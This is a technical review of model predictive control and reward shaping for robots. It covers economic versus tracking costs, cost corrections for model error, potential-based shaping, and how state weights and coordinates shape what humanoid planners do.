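A tracking controller that settles at the best steady state has an average cost of exactly $\bar\ell_e$, so economic MPC does no worse on average. It may also do no better, because if staying at that steady state is the best way to run the system, the economic controller will settle there too under some technical conditions.

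This is weaker support for dropping an expert reference than it may seem, because an average over unlimited time can hide any amount of loss at the beginning, and a 9-second push falls entirely within that beginning. Köhler and colleagues also give a version for periodic operation, which suits walking or racing laps, but they report that guarantees beyond the periodic case remain largely open. They mention robot motion planning as a problem where looking for a periodic solution may make no sense.

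How the controller treats the end of the plan also matters. Köhler and colleagues note that MPC without a specially designed terminal cost or terminal set is particularly popular in robotics experiments. If the best operation is a cycle, an economic controller of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly, however long its horizon.

Köhler and colleagues cite many examples where economic MPC performed significantly better than tracking, yet they write that tracking "remains the norm" in industry, partly because it is simple and guarantees stability at the chosen state. They also note that economic MPC needs extra modifications to match that performance guarantee when conditions change, and that it doesn't necessarily keep the system stable. This makes a plant harder to supervise, since an operator who sees large fluctuations can't easily tell a profitable manoeuvre from a fault. Huang and colleagues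 add that economic MPC often takes much more computation. According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), designers may also replace the true cost with an approximation that is easier to optimise, often a convex penalty on deviation from a reference.

One compromise between the two that Köhler and colleagues list is to add a penalty to the economic cost for any change of state. A large enough penalty makes the best steady state stable. An engineer who adds an expert tracking term to a task cost makes a similar trade, giving up some performance for more predictable behaviour.

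### When the true cost is the wrong cost to plan with

All of this assumes the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the plan that minimises the true task cost in the model is generally not the best plan in reality, and a planner can sometimes do better by minimising a different cost. Gros and Zanon (2019) prove in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, a suitable change of cost fully compensates for the model's errors.

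The theorem uses two functions from reinforcement learning. $V_\star(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ onwards on the real system. $Q_\star(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and all later actions are the best ones. If $L$ is the true cost of one step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later costs, then $Q_\star(s,a)=L(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_\star(s_+)]$, where $s_+$ is the next real state. Gros and Zanon replace $L$ with

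$$\hat L(s,a)=Q_\star(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_\star(\hat s_+)]=L(s,a)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb E[V_\star(s_+)]-\mathbb E[V_\star(\hat s_+)]\Big)$$

where $\hat s_+$ is the next state according to the model. The bracket is the amount by which the model makes the future look cheaper than it is. If the model is exact, the bracket is zero and the true cost is the right one.

With $\hat L$ as the running cost and $V_\star$ as the terminal cost, a planner with the wrong model chooses the optimal actions for the real system at any horizon, if $V_\star$ has a finite expected value at every state the model predicts under the optimal policy. In the proof, the $V_\star$ terms of successive states cancel when the costs along a predicted trajectory are added up. This leaves $V_\star$ at the starting state plus a penalty for each action, which is zero if the action is optimal and positive otherwise. If the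 horizon is infinite and there is no terminal cost, the theorem also requires the discounted value of the predicted state to shrink to zero as the prediction extends further ahead.

Gros and Zanon illustrate that last requirement with a system whose state is a single number. The real system follows $s_+=s+a$, the true cost is $s^2+2a^2$, undiscounted, and the best action is $a=-0.5s$. The table compares planners with an infinite horizon that must bring the model's state to rest. The fourth and fifth rows use the wrong model from their example, and the second and third use a model with a milder error for comparison.

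| Model's next state | Cost used for planning | Chosen action | Total cost on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s+a$ (correct) | true cost | $-0.50s$ | $2.00s^2$ |
| $1.2s+a$ | true cost | $-0.68s$ | $2.15s^2$ |
| $1.2s+a$ | $0.12s^2-0.8sa+2a^2$ | $-0.50s$ | $2.00s^2$ |
| $2s+a$ | true cost | $-1.57s$ | $8.75s^2$ |
| $2s+a$ | $-5s^2-4sa+2a^2$ | $-1.33s$ | $5.13s^2$ |

The altered cost recovers the exact best action with the milder error but not with the larger one. With the larger error, the best action for the real system would make the model's state grow by half at every step, so the planner has to reject it and pick another. Even then, the altered cost leads to a better result than the true cost.

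Computing $\hat L$ requires $V_\star$ and the real dynamics, and an engineer who had both would not need the wrong model, an objection that *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) also makes. Gros and Zanon therefore let reinforcement learning adjust the planner from experience, and concede that their adjustable cost functions can only approximate $\hat L$. On a simulated evaporation process with random disturbances, the tuned planner cut costs by about 7% compared with an earlier tuning method that relied on the undisturbed model. It did so by keeping the product's concentration further above the minimum for quality. When the simulated process matched the model exactly, learning left the settings almost unchanged, as expected. Learning could also change a constant in the model and the limits on the states, so the 7% reduction is not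 due to the cost function alone.

Anand, Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, keep the true cost and ask what condition the model must meet. Every action that is optimal under the model must also be optimal in reality, even if the predicted costs are wrong. A model that fits the data more closely does not necessarily meet this condition.

The theorem refutes one general objection to expert tracking, that any departure from the true task cost must make control worse. It doesn't show that staying close to an expert is the right departure. The correction in $\hat L$ depends on where the model is wrong, but a tracking term depends on where the expert went. The example of the car in the corner shows that the two can agree or conflict. Suppose a model error makes 13 m/s look like the best speed, when the best is really 10 and the expert drove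 at 8. The planner now chooses $x=(13+8w)/(1+w)$. Without tracking, the true loss is 9. It falls to zero at $w=1.5$, then rises towards 4 as the weight grows further. But if the expert had driven at 15 m/s, every increase in the weight would raise the true loss.

### Cost shaping on a path-following robot

In *Context-aware Cost Shaping to Reduce the Impact of Model Error*, McKinnon and Schoellig tested a practical correction of this kind on a real wheeled robot. The robot repeatedly drove a 73 m outdoor course using MPC with a three-second horizon. Its task cost was itself a tracking cost, with most of the weight on position and heading relative to a given path. The model was inaccurate in two places, a bumpy stretch and a sharp turn where the robot skidded.

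At every control step, their method stores the planner's predicted cost for each future step. When that step arrives, the method compares the prediction with the robot's actual cost. It learns from earlier runs how this difference depends on speed at each part of the course, and the planner adds the expected difference to its cost. This follows the same idea as $\hat L$ but doesn't implement the theorem, because it corrects the cost of each step within the horizon and doesn't use $V_\star$.

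McKinnon and Schoellig compared this cost learning with learning a better model, and with doing both, over six runs each. Cost learning reduced the cost of completing the course after three runs, and the combination did so after one. Model learning alone lowered the average cost slightly but did not lower the cumulative cost. The robot's behaviour changed mainly by slowing down on the bumps and in the turn. Compared with model learning alone, the combination also cut the planner's average prediction error by 50% for speed and 46% for turn rate, partly because the slower robot spent less time in conditions that the model described badly.

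The comparison favours cost learning somewhat, because its fixed model started with parameters fitted to similar conditions. McKinnon and Schoellig acknowledge that the result could have been arbitrarily bad with a different initial model. A learned correction can also become outdated. When they loaded the robot with 133 kg of gravel, the errors in predicted cost rose in the sharp turn. After the robot had driven both with and without the load, it did better by giving more weight to earlier runs with similar errors than by weighting all its past data equally.

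## Can expert knowledge be added without changing the best plan?

Expert knowledge can be added without changing the best plan if the extra reward at each step is the change in some function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for reinforcement learning in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), and the method is now called potential-based shaping. An engineer can take the function from an expert, and the best plan stays the same even if the expert was wrong. This guarantee applies to the full problem, but a planner with a short horizon solves a shortened one, where the function does affect the plan.

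### The theorem and its proof

Let $R$ be the task reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward of each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that a policy is optimal for $R+F$ exactly when it is optimal for $R$. To see why, add up the shaping over $T$ steps of any trajectory:

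$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the final state's term vanishes as $T$ grows, and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. A policy can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, adds that this also protects near-optimal policies, so a policy that was 2 points short of the best is still 2 points short. Without discounting, the final state's term does not shrink, so the theorem requires every run to end in the same final state, where $\Phi$ is zero.

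Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) states that for any other shaping reward, there is some problem in which it changes the optimal policy. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular problem, as with the car in the previous section when the expert already drives at the best speed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

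### A bicycle that rides in circles

Klassen's slides describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

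In a small example from the slides, the bicycle has four positions in a row before the goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every forward move, going forward gives 2 and going back gives -1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 from each trip forward and back, and it can repeat the trip forever.

If the four positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 9, a forward move still earns the bonus of 3, but a backward move loses 3. A trip forward and back loses a total of 2, as it did before shaping. Shaping adds exactly 9 to the total reward of any ride from the first position to the goal, however many detours it includes.

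In a similar example from Parr, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learns to vibrate against it and never tries to score.

### Why a tracking penalty fails the test

A tracking penalty depends on how far the robot is from the reference at each step, so two routes between the same endpoints can have different total penalties. Suppose a robot can walk to a box along the expert's straight path, which crosses a wet patch, or along a detour that runs 1 m to the side for two steps. With a tracking weight of 1, the straight path has a penalty of 0 and the detour has a penalty of 2. If the detour lowers the task cost by 1.5, the planner still chooses the path through the wet patch.

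Using the same errors as a potential leaves the best plan unchanged. Without discounting, the penalty is 1 when the robot steps away from the reference, 0 while it walks alongside, and −1 when it returns. The total is 0 on both paths, so the planner takes the detour.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two forms on learned policies in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds, and added rewards for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 m and a symmetric leg posture. They set these targets by hand, without an expert recording. They did ten training runs with the rewards used directly and ten with the rewards used as potentials.

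| | Direct rewards | Same rewards as potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Average body height (target 0.60 m) | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |
| Variance between training runs | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Effect of raising the weights up to tenfold | Policy overfits to the added reward | Little change |

The robot ran with its body higher when the height target could not outweigh the task. Potentials sped up learning only slightly, so their main benefit was that the weights needed less tuning. Directly rewarding an upright torso did the most harm at high weights, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

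The experiment did not use the exact form of the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they set that discount to 1 while the learner kept its own at 0.99. The problem is easy to reproduce. If the potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905, the discounted form gives $0.99\times0.905-0.900=-0.004$, which penalises an improvement. With a shaping discount of 1, however, the total becomes

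$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The last part is an ordinary tracking reward at about 1% of its nominal weight. If we ignore runs that end early, the potential version had direct weights of about 0.01 on each quantity, compared with 5, 2 and 1 in the direct version. Some bias remains, but it's small even after a tenfold increase, which fits the low sensitivity Jeon and colleagues measured.

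### In a planner, the potential becomes a terminal cost

A planner adds up costs over $H$ steps and stops. The shaping formula is the same for costs, except that $\Phi$ should now be low in good states. Over the horizon, the shaping adds up to

$$\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All candidate plans start from the measured state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all of them. The shaping therefore affects their ranking only through a terminal cost on the last predicted state. Adding the shaping at every step ranks the plans the same way as adding that terminal cost alone.

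A terminal cost gives the planner more freedom than a tracking term does. The robot can leave the expert's path anywhere within the horizon, as long as the plan ends in a state with a low estimated cost for the rest of the task. But some benefits of tracking are lost, because the terminal cost doesn't penalise unusual intermediate states, where a learned model may be wrong, and it adds curvature only through the last state.

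A terminal cost changes a short-sighted planner's plan, and the new plan can be better or worse. Suppose a one-step planner with no discounting is at a fork where going left costs 2 now and 10 later, and going right costs 3 now and 1 later.

| Terminal cost (left, right) | Predicted totals (left, right) | Choice | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 3 | left | 12 |
| exact: 10, 1 | 12, 4 | right | 4 |
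| rough: 8, 3 | 10, 6 | right | 4 |
| poor: 5, 6 | 7, 9 | left | 12 |

The rough estimate is good enough because it still ranks the two routes correctly. In the last row, each estimate is wrong by 5 in opposite directions, so together the errors can offset a difference of up to 10 between the routes. A planner that looked all the way to the end would choose correctly in every row.

### Truncated Horizon Policy Search

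Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied this trade-off with the expert's cost-to-go as the potential. The cost-to-go of a state is the total cost that the expert would still pay from there, and their estimate of it is $\hat V^e$. They look for a policy that minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\gamma^k\,\hat V^e(s_k)+\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\hat V^e(s_0)$$

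where $c$ is the task cost and $k$ is the number of steps it considers. With $k=1$ this is a form of imitation learning that follows the expert's estimated costs one step at a time. As $k$ goes to infinity, the expert's influence vanishes and only the task cost matters. If $\hat V^e$ equals the optimal cost-to-go $V^*$, one step is enough.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the error in $\hat V^e$ compared with $V^*$. It includes the expert's own mistakes as well as errors in estimating the expert's costs. Sun and colleagues prove two results:

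- With $k=1$, there are problems in which the policy is worse than the best one by an amount of order $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.
- With $k>1$, the gap is at most of order $\varepsilon\gamma^k/(1-\gamma^k)$.

For $\gamma=0.9$, these are $9\varepsilon$ for one step and about $0.54\varepsilon$ for ten. This notation omits a factor of 2 that appears in the proofs, so the actual figures are $18\varepsilon$ and $1.07\varepsilon$.

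The one-step result comes from a problem with two rows of states. Each state costs 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, and the agent can move to either row at every step. The best policy stays in the top row, for a total cost of 0. Suppose the estimated value is slightly more than 0.5 for every top state and slightly less than 0.5 for every bottom state. Each estimate is then wrong by about 0.5, and the bottom row looks slightly better. A one-step planner therefore always moves to the bottom row, for a total cost of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=9$, which is $18\varepsilon$.

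For $k$ steps, the estimate enters only at the end, where it can mislead the comparison with the best policy by at most $2\gamma^k\varepsilon$. The same loss can recur every $k$ steps, discounted each time by $\gamma^k$, so the total is at most

$$2\gamma^k\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma^k+\gamma^{2k}+\dots)=\frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\varepsilon$$

This proof assumes that a single fixed policy minimises the $k$-step cost from every state. This assumption often fails in MPC, where the planner executes one action and then replans. In the two-row problem with $k=2$, every plan stays in the top row for one step and then drops to the bottom. An MPC controller replans before each drop, so it never executes one and incurs no cost.

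Replanning helps here, but its general guarantee is weaker. A $k$-step MPC planner makes the same choices as a one-step planner whose terminal cost comes from a $(k-1)$-step plan. The error in that terminal cost is at most $\gamma^{k-1}\varepsilon$, so the one-step bound becomes $2\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

| Steps $k$ | Bound of Sun and colleagues, $\gamma=0.9$ | Bound with replanning after every action |
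|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18\varepsilon$ | $18\varepsilon$ |
| 5 | $2.9\varepsilon$ | $11.8\varepsilon$ |
| 10 | $1.07\varepsilon$ | $7.0\varepsilon$ |
| 20 | $0.28\varepsilon$ | $2.4\varepsilon$ |

Both bounds describe the worst case and grow quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps, even the stronger bound is $19\varepsilon$. These formulas provide no guarantee for the many MPC controllers that use no discount.

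Sun and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation with learned policies. They trained an expert with a standard reinforcement-learning method (TRPO-GAE), recorded some of its trajectories, and fitted $\hat V^e$ to them. They then discarded the expert and trained new policies with the shaped cost, running 25 random seeds per setting and tuning only $k$.

On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up, the reward arrives only on success. Sun and colleagues made the task harder by limiting each attempt to 200 steps. Policies with $k=50$ and $k=100$ clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, and policies learned faster at every tested value of $k$. On four continuous tasks, including a hopping robot and a swimming one, good performance required $k$ to be about 20 to 30% of the full horizon. Policies with $k=1$ learned very little on these tasks, which Sun and colleagues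 attribute to the poor estimate, since the expert's trajectories may cover only a small part of the possible states. They report these comparisons as learning curves, which show how the methods rank but not their exact final scores.

Shaping also helped when $k$ was the full horizon. In theory it should not change the best policy in that case, so the gain must come from easier learning.

### Cost rotation in economic MPC

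Control engineers use the same cancelling sum to prove that economic MPC, which minimises a running cost such as energy, is stable. Kordabad and Gros (2021), in *Verification of Dissipativity and Evaluation of Storage Function in Economic Nonlinear MPC*, describe the method. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the economic cost minus its value at the best steady state, and let $f(s,a)$ be the next state. The rotated cost is

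$$\bar\ell(s,a)=\ell(s,a)+\lambda(s)-\lambda(f(s,a))$$

where $\lambda$ is called a storage function. This is potential-based shaping with $\Phi=-\lambda$ and $\gamma=1$. Engineers choose $\lambda$ so that the rotated cost is zero at the best steady state and positive everywhere else. The rotated cost is then a tracking cost, and the standard stability proofs for tracking apply to it.

For example, suppose a heated building is $s$ degrees warmer than the air outdoors. In each step it loses half of that warmth and the heater adds $a$ degrees, so the next state is $0.5s+a$. The cost per step is $4a+(s-11)^2$, where the first term is for heat and the second is for discomfort. The best steady state is $s=10$ with $a=5$, which costs 21 per step. Switching the heater off at $s=10$ costs only 1 in that step, so it seems to save 20 if the planner looks only one step ahead.

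The saving is an illusion because the building ends the step 5 degrees colder, and that heat costs 20 to replace. The storage function $\lambda(s)=4(s-10)$ values stored heat at its price, and the rotated cost becomes

$$\bar\ell=4a+(s-11)^2-21+4(s-10)-4(0.5s+a-10)=(s-10)^2$$

In this example, a tracking cost with the right reference and weights can replace the heating bill and the discomfort without changing the best long-run plan. But if an engineer also penalised changes in the heater setting, as many tracking costs do, the plan would change.

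The equivalence holds over an infinite horizon if the state settles at the best steady state. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* that over a finite horizon, the value of the last state has to stay in the sum. An economic planner for the building would need a terminal cost of $-\lambda(s_H)$, a credit for the heat left at the end. Without it, the planner lets the building cool towards the end of every plan.

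A suitable $\lambda$ is hard to find for most nonlinear systems, so Kordabad and Gros use reinforcement learning to find it. They prove that the result is valid if a solution exists and their adjustable functions can represent it. Some systems have no solution. If the best operation is a cycle, no rotated cost can favour a steady state while preserving the best plan.

Cost rotation also gives little reason to track an expert's recording, because its reference and weights both come from the system and the economic cost, which a demonstration doesn't supply.

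### A potential built from one demonstration

Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, construct a potential from an expert's demonstrations and from earlier data on other tasks. Their test is a simulated robot arm that has to push a puck into a U-shaped slot, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They build the potential in three steps:

1. Train a controller to push the puck to random points up to 0.1 m away, in an environment without the slot. This also gives an estimate $\tilde V_g(s;s_d)$ of how quickly the puck can get from state $s$ to a nearby state $s_d$.
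2. Record a demonstration of the full task. If the state $s_t$ is $n$ steps from the end, give it the value $\gamma^n$, so that later states score higher.
3. For any state $s$, find the point on the demonstration within reach that maximises the sum of the two values, and use that sum as $\Phi(s)$:

$$\Phi(s)=\max_{s_t}\big[\gamma^{n(s_t)}+\tilde V_g(s;s_t)\big]$$

With several demonstrations, the method takes the highest value among them. Discounted values along a path should be multiplied, so the sum is only a rough guide to the true value of a state. The theorem allows this rough estimate because it holds for any function of the state.

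The demonstrations came from a deliberately poor hand-coded expert that took about 100 steps. The method needs only the puck's positions, so a person could also demonstrate the task by moving the puck by hand. Koprulu and colleagues provided one demonstration for each starting area and trained ten agents per method. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | One starting area | Two starting areas | One area, point-cloud input |
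|---|---|---|---|
| Potential only | 88% | 95% | 93% |
| Demonstration added to the training data, no shaping | 30% | 47% | 85% |
| Behaviour cloning with 100 demonstrations | 51% | 22% | 0% |

The successful shaped policies finished in about 30 steps, less than a third of the expert's time. The best imitation method took around 90 steps when it succeeded. A tracking term tied to the demonstration's timing would have penalised the faster policies for being ahead of the expert, although Koprulu and colleagues did not test one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards shaping, because only the shaped agents used information from the earlier pushing data about how to move the puck.

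Koprulu and colleagues also tried shortening the effective horizon early in training. They started with a discount factor of 0, so the agent chose whatever raised the potential most, and then gradually increased the discount factor to its normal value. This is similar to raising $k$ during training in the method of Sun and colleagues. Koprulu and colleagues prove that following the potential greedily reaches the goal if some demonstration state is within reach from every state, and if some action always brings the agent closer to it, as measured by the estimate. Because these conditions are strong, the discount factor has to rise again. The effect on final success was mixed. With one starting area and no demonstration in the training data, average success was 69% with the gradual increase and 88% without it.

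### What the guarantee leaves out

A few demonstrations provide little information for estimating the potential in states the expert never visited. A bad potential only slows learning over the full horizon, but it causes a short-horizon planner to make bad decisions, because the planner favours end states whose estimated cost-to-go is too low, just as it exploits errors in a learned model. Koprulu and colleagues limit this risk by setting $\Phi$ to zero when no demonstration state is within reach, but the agent then gets no guidance.

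Even if the optimum is unchanged, the optimiser may not reach it. When Koprulu and colleagues combined the potential with demonstrations in the training data, average success with two starting areas was 77%, but the median was 95%. Those figures are consistent with eight agents learning the task and two learning almost nothing, although all ten had the same optimal policy.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as adding $\Phi$ to the initial value estimates and learning without shaping. The expert's knowledge therefore affects learning as a first guess, which experience then corrects. Early exploration goes to useful places if the guess is good and elsewhere if it is poor, and the theorem does not limit how long the correction takes.

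Without shaping, the humanoid of Jeon and colleagues learned to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this made early falls less likely, and it often failed in fast turns. With shaping potentials, it learned a normal gait and scored slightly higher on the unshaped reward. Training without shaping had therefore settled on a gait that was not the best solution to the original problem.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the plan that is best under the planner's model. If the model is wrong, that plan may be poor on the real robot, and potential-based shaping over a full horizon will not change it. Gros and Zanon's correction works by changing which plan is best under the wrong model. A tracking term can also change the best plan, but the new plan may be better or worse on the real robot.

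## What do the state weights do?

The state weights determine which deviations from the expert a planner allows first when it can't remove all of them. If the robot could follow the reference exactly without incurring any other penalty, the weights would make no difference, because every error would be zero.

Suppose a robot has shorter arms than the demonstrator, and its planner controls a single number $u$, the distance between its torso and the box. Matching the demonstrator's torso requires $a=50$ cm, but putting the hands on the box requires $b=40$ cm. The planner minimises $q_1(u-a)^2+q_2(u-b)^2$, and the slope of this cost is zero at

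$$u=\frac{q_1a+q_2b}{q_1+q_2}$$

With equal weights the robot stands at 45 cm, and both errors are 5 cm. With nine times as much weight on the hands, it stands at 41 cm, so the torso is 9 cm off and the hands are 1 cm short. The two errors are inversely proportional to their weights and always add up to 10 cm in this example, so changing the weights only shifts error between the torso and the hands. No finite weight brings the hands to the box here, so the planner needs another cost term to close the last centimetre, such as one on the position of the box.

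### Tracking error against effort

State weights also compete with the cost of control. Let $x$ now be the deviation from the reference, and let the control change it directly, so that the next deviation is $x'=x+u$. The planner minimises the sum of $qx^2+ru^2$ over all future steps. If $Px^2$ is the lowest possible total from $x$, then

$$Px^2=\min_u\big[qx^2+ru^2+P(x+u)^2\big]$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best action:

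$$u=-Kx,\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+r},\qquad P=\frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4qr}}{2}$$

$K$ is the feedback gain, the fraction of the current error that the controller is meant to remove in one step. MPC with a long horizon and this cost behaves the same way. Multiplying $q$ and $r$ by the same number multiplies $P$ by that number and leaves $K$ unchanged, so only the ratio $q/r$ matters. If the cost also contains a task objective, multiplying both weights does change the plan, because it scales the overall tracking weight $w$.

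The table gives sums of the squared errors and squared controls over all steps, starting from an error of 1. The noise column gives the typical size of the true state's fluctuations, as a fraction of the random error in each measurement. In the last column, the controller receives every measurement two steps late and does not account for the delay.

| $q/r$ | Gain $K$ | Total squared error | Total squared control | Wobble from noise | With a two-step delay |
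|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.40 | error dies out |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.67 | error oscillates forever |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.92 | error grows |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 reduces the squared error by only 14% but takes 89% more squared control. The controller also reacts more strongly to measurement errors. With the delay, it keeps correcting an error it has already removed, and at the highest gain each overcorrection is larger than the last. Raising every state weight to track the expert more closely can therefore make a robot shake or fall.

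### Units and acceptable errors

A weight has no meaning without the unit of its error. An error of 0.1 m is 10 cm, so the number is 100 times larger in centimetres and its square is 10,000 times larger. A weight of 40 for metres therefore expresses the same preference as a weight of 0.004 for centimetres. The problem is harder to notice when a cost mixes metres, radians and radians per second, because equal weights look neutral but treat an error of one metre and an error of one radian (57°) as equally bad.

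The usual remedy is Bryson's rule, named after the control engineer Arthur Bryson. The engineer decides on the largest acceptable value of each error and each control, and sets

$$q_i=\frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable error}_i)^2},\qquad r_j=\frac{1}{(\text{largest acceptable control}_j)^2}$$

If the box may be 5 cm off and the torso 20 cm off, their weights are 400 and 25 when the errors are measured in metres. Each weighted squared error equals 1 at its limit, whatever the unit. The rule lets an engineer choose weights from the errors the task allows instead of guessing abstract numbers. It's only a starting point, because it treats the errors separately even though correcting one can make another worse.

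### The choice of coordinates

Choosing whether to describe a posture by joint angles or hand positions also sets weights. If a small change $x$ in the joint angles changes the hand positions by $y=Jx$, a cost $y^\top Qy$ on hand positions equals a cost $x^\top(J^\top QJ)x$ on joint angles. The matrix $J^\top QJ$ usually has off-diagonal entries, even if $Q$ is diagonal.

For example, suppose the fingertips are 60 cm from the shoulder and 15 cm from the wrist. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves them 6 cm, while turning the wrist by the same angle moves them 1.5 cm. A cost on joint angles with equal weights is the same for both errors, but a cost on squared fingertip position error is 16 times as large for the shoulder. Errors can also cancel. If the wrist then turns back by 0.4 radians, the fingertips return to their original position and the position cost falls to zero, while the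 joint-angle cost rises.

For box pushing, the frame of reference matters as much. If the box has slipped 10 cm from its recorded path, a cost on the hands' global position pulls them to where the box should have been. Zhuang and colleagues instead measure the hands' position relative to the box, which keeps the hands on the box even when it slips. They add that this prevents odd contacts such as pushing with the forearms.

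The choice of coordinates can give an error zero weight. In *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data*, Tsai, Vu and Liu (2026) train policies with rewards that measure the body relative to its root, a fixed point on the trunk. They argue that forcing the root to match the reference often upsets balance. Their rewards therefore don't penalize drifting across the room, which is harmless in shadow boxing but matters when the robot must deliver a box to a marked spot.

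Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, a collection of human motions for training humanoids, measure both kinds of error. One of their policies had a reward with a weight of 1.0 for the positions of its body parts relative to the robot, and a reward with a weight of 0.5 for the global position of one body part. On the new motions it completed in simulation, its joints were off by an average of 28 mm relative to the body and 112 mm in the room. The weights explain at most part of this difference, because the policy had no measurement of its global position and so could not correct drift.

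### Reading published weights

Published weights show what their designers thought mattered, but the raw numbers are hard to compare. The table below converts the weights of two sampling planners into equivalent errors. Each entry is the error that, on its own, adds the same penalty as moving the object 5 cm from its reference position.

| Tracked quantity | Zhuang and colleagues, box pushing | *GRASP*, two robot hands | *GRASP*, humanoid with an object |
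|---|---|---|---|
| Object orientation | 4° | 10° | 10° |
| Hand position | 8 cm, relative to the box | 50 cm | no separate term |
| Position of the robot's base or pelvis | 14 cm | no separate term | 5 cm |
| Orientation of the base or pelvis | 128° | no separate term | 3° |
| Angle of one joint | 37° to 91° | beyond the joint's range | 3° |

Zhuang and colleagues' planner gives the box's position a weight of 40, the hands' position relative to the box 15, and the joint angles between 0.04 and 0.24. They print formulas only for the torso and foot terms, so the first column assumes squared errors in metres and radians throughout. The small joint weights suit their aim of letting the robot change its posture for a heavier box or a steeper ramp. The base can turn almost freely because a separate term, with a weight of 20, controls how far the torso leans.

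The number of terms also acts as an implicit weight. An error in one joint is penalized very little, but the robot has 23 joints. If their penalties are summed, an error of somewhere between 8° and 19° in every joint at once is penalized as much as the 5 cm error in the box's position.

With two robot hands, *GRASP* uses weights of 1 for the object's position, 0.1 for the position of each hand and 0.003 for each finger joint. It applies the weights before squaring, then takes the square root of the sum. In a squared cost, the equivalent weight on the object would be about 111,000 times the weight on a finger joint. The planner therefore has to move the object as the person did, but it can use almost any grasp. This is reasonable for a method that converts human motion to hands with different numbers of joints.

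The square root also makes a hand error count for less when the object is off its path. When the object is exactly on its path, moving a hand 10 cm from its reference adds 0.01 to the cost. When the object is already 10 cm off, the same hand error adds only 0.0005. The planner therefore mainly corrects the object until it is nearly right, and then the hands. With an ordinary sum of squared errors, the hand error would add the same amount in both cases.

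For humanoid motions without objects, *GRASP* uses weights of 3 for pelvis position and 1 each for pelvis rotation, joint angles and contact. For motions with an object, it lowers the pelvis position weight to 1, drops the contact term, and adds weights of 1 for the object's position and 0.3 for its rotation. The average pelvis error was 6 cm on the motions with objects, compared with 2 cm and 5 cm on two collections without them. Lowering the pelvis position weight should increase this error, but the motions and search settings also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights.

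Neither *GRASP* nor Zhuang and colleagues report how their results change with the state weights, and Tsai and colleagues say only that they chose theirs empirically. The tables therefore show that certain settings work, but not how many others would work as well. The closest test so far comes from Jeon and colleagues, whose running humanoid overfitted to posture targets at high weights. That test used learned policies and no expert recording.

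Sometimes no weight expresses what the designer wants. On a steep ramp the robot has to place its feet further back than the demonstrator did on level ground. With an ordinary squared cost on foot position, Zhuang and colleagues found that the feet stayed near the recorded footprints, the robot couldn't lean far enough, and the box stalled. A lower weight would have freed the feet, but it would also have discarded the recorded foot placement as a guide. They kept a weight of 15 and added a dead zone of width $\delta$ in each direction:

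$$c_{\text{foot}}=15\,\big\|\max(|e|-\delta,\,0)\big\|^2$$

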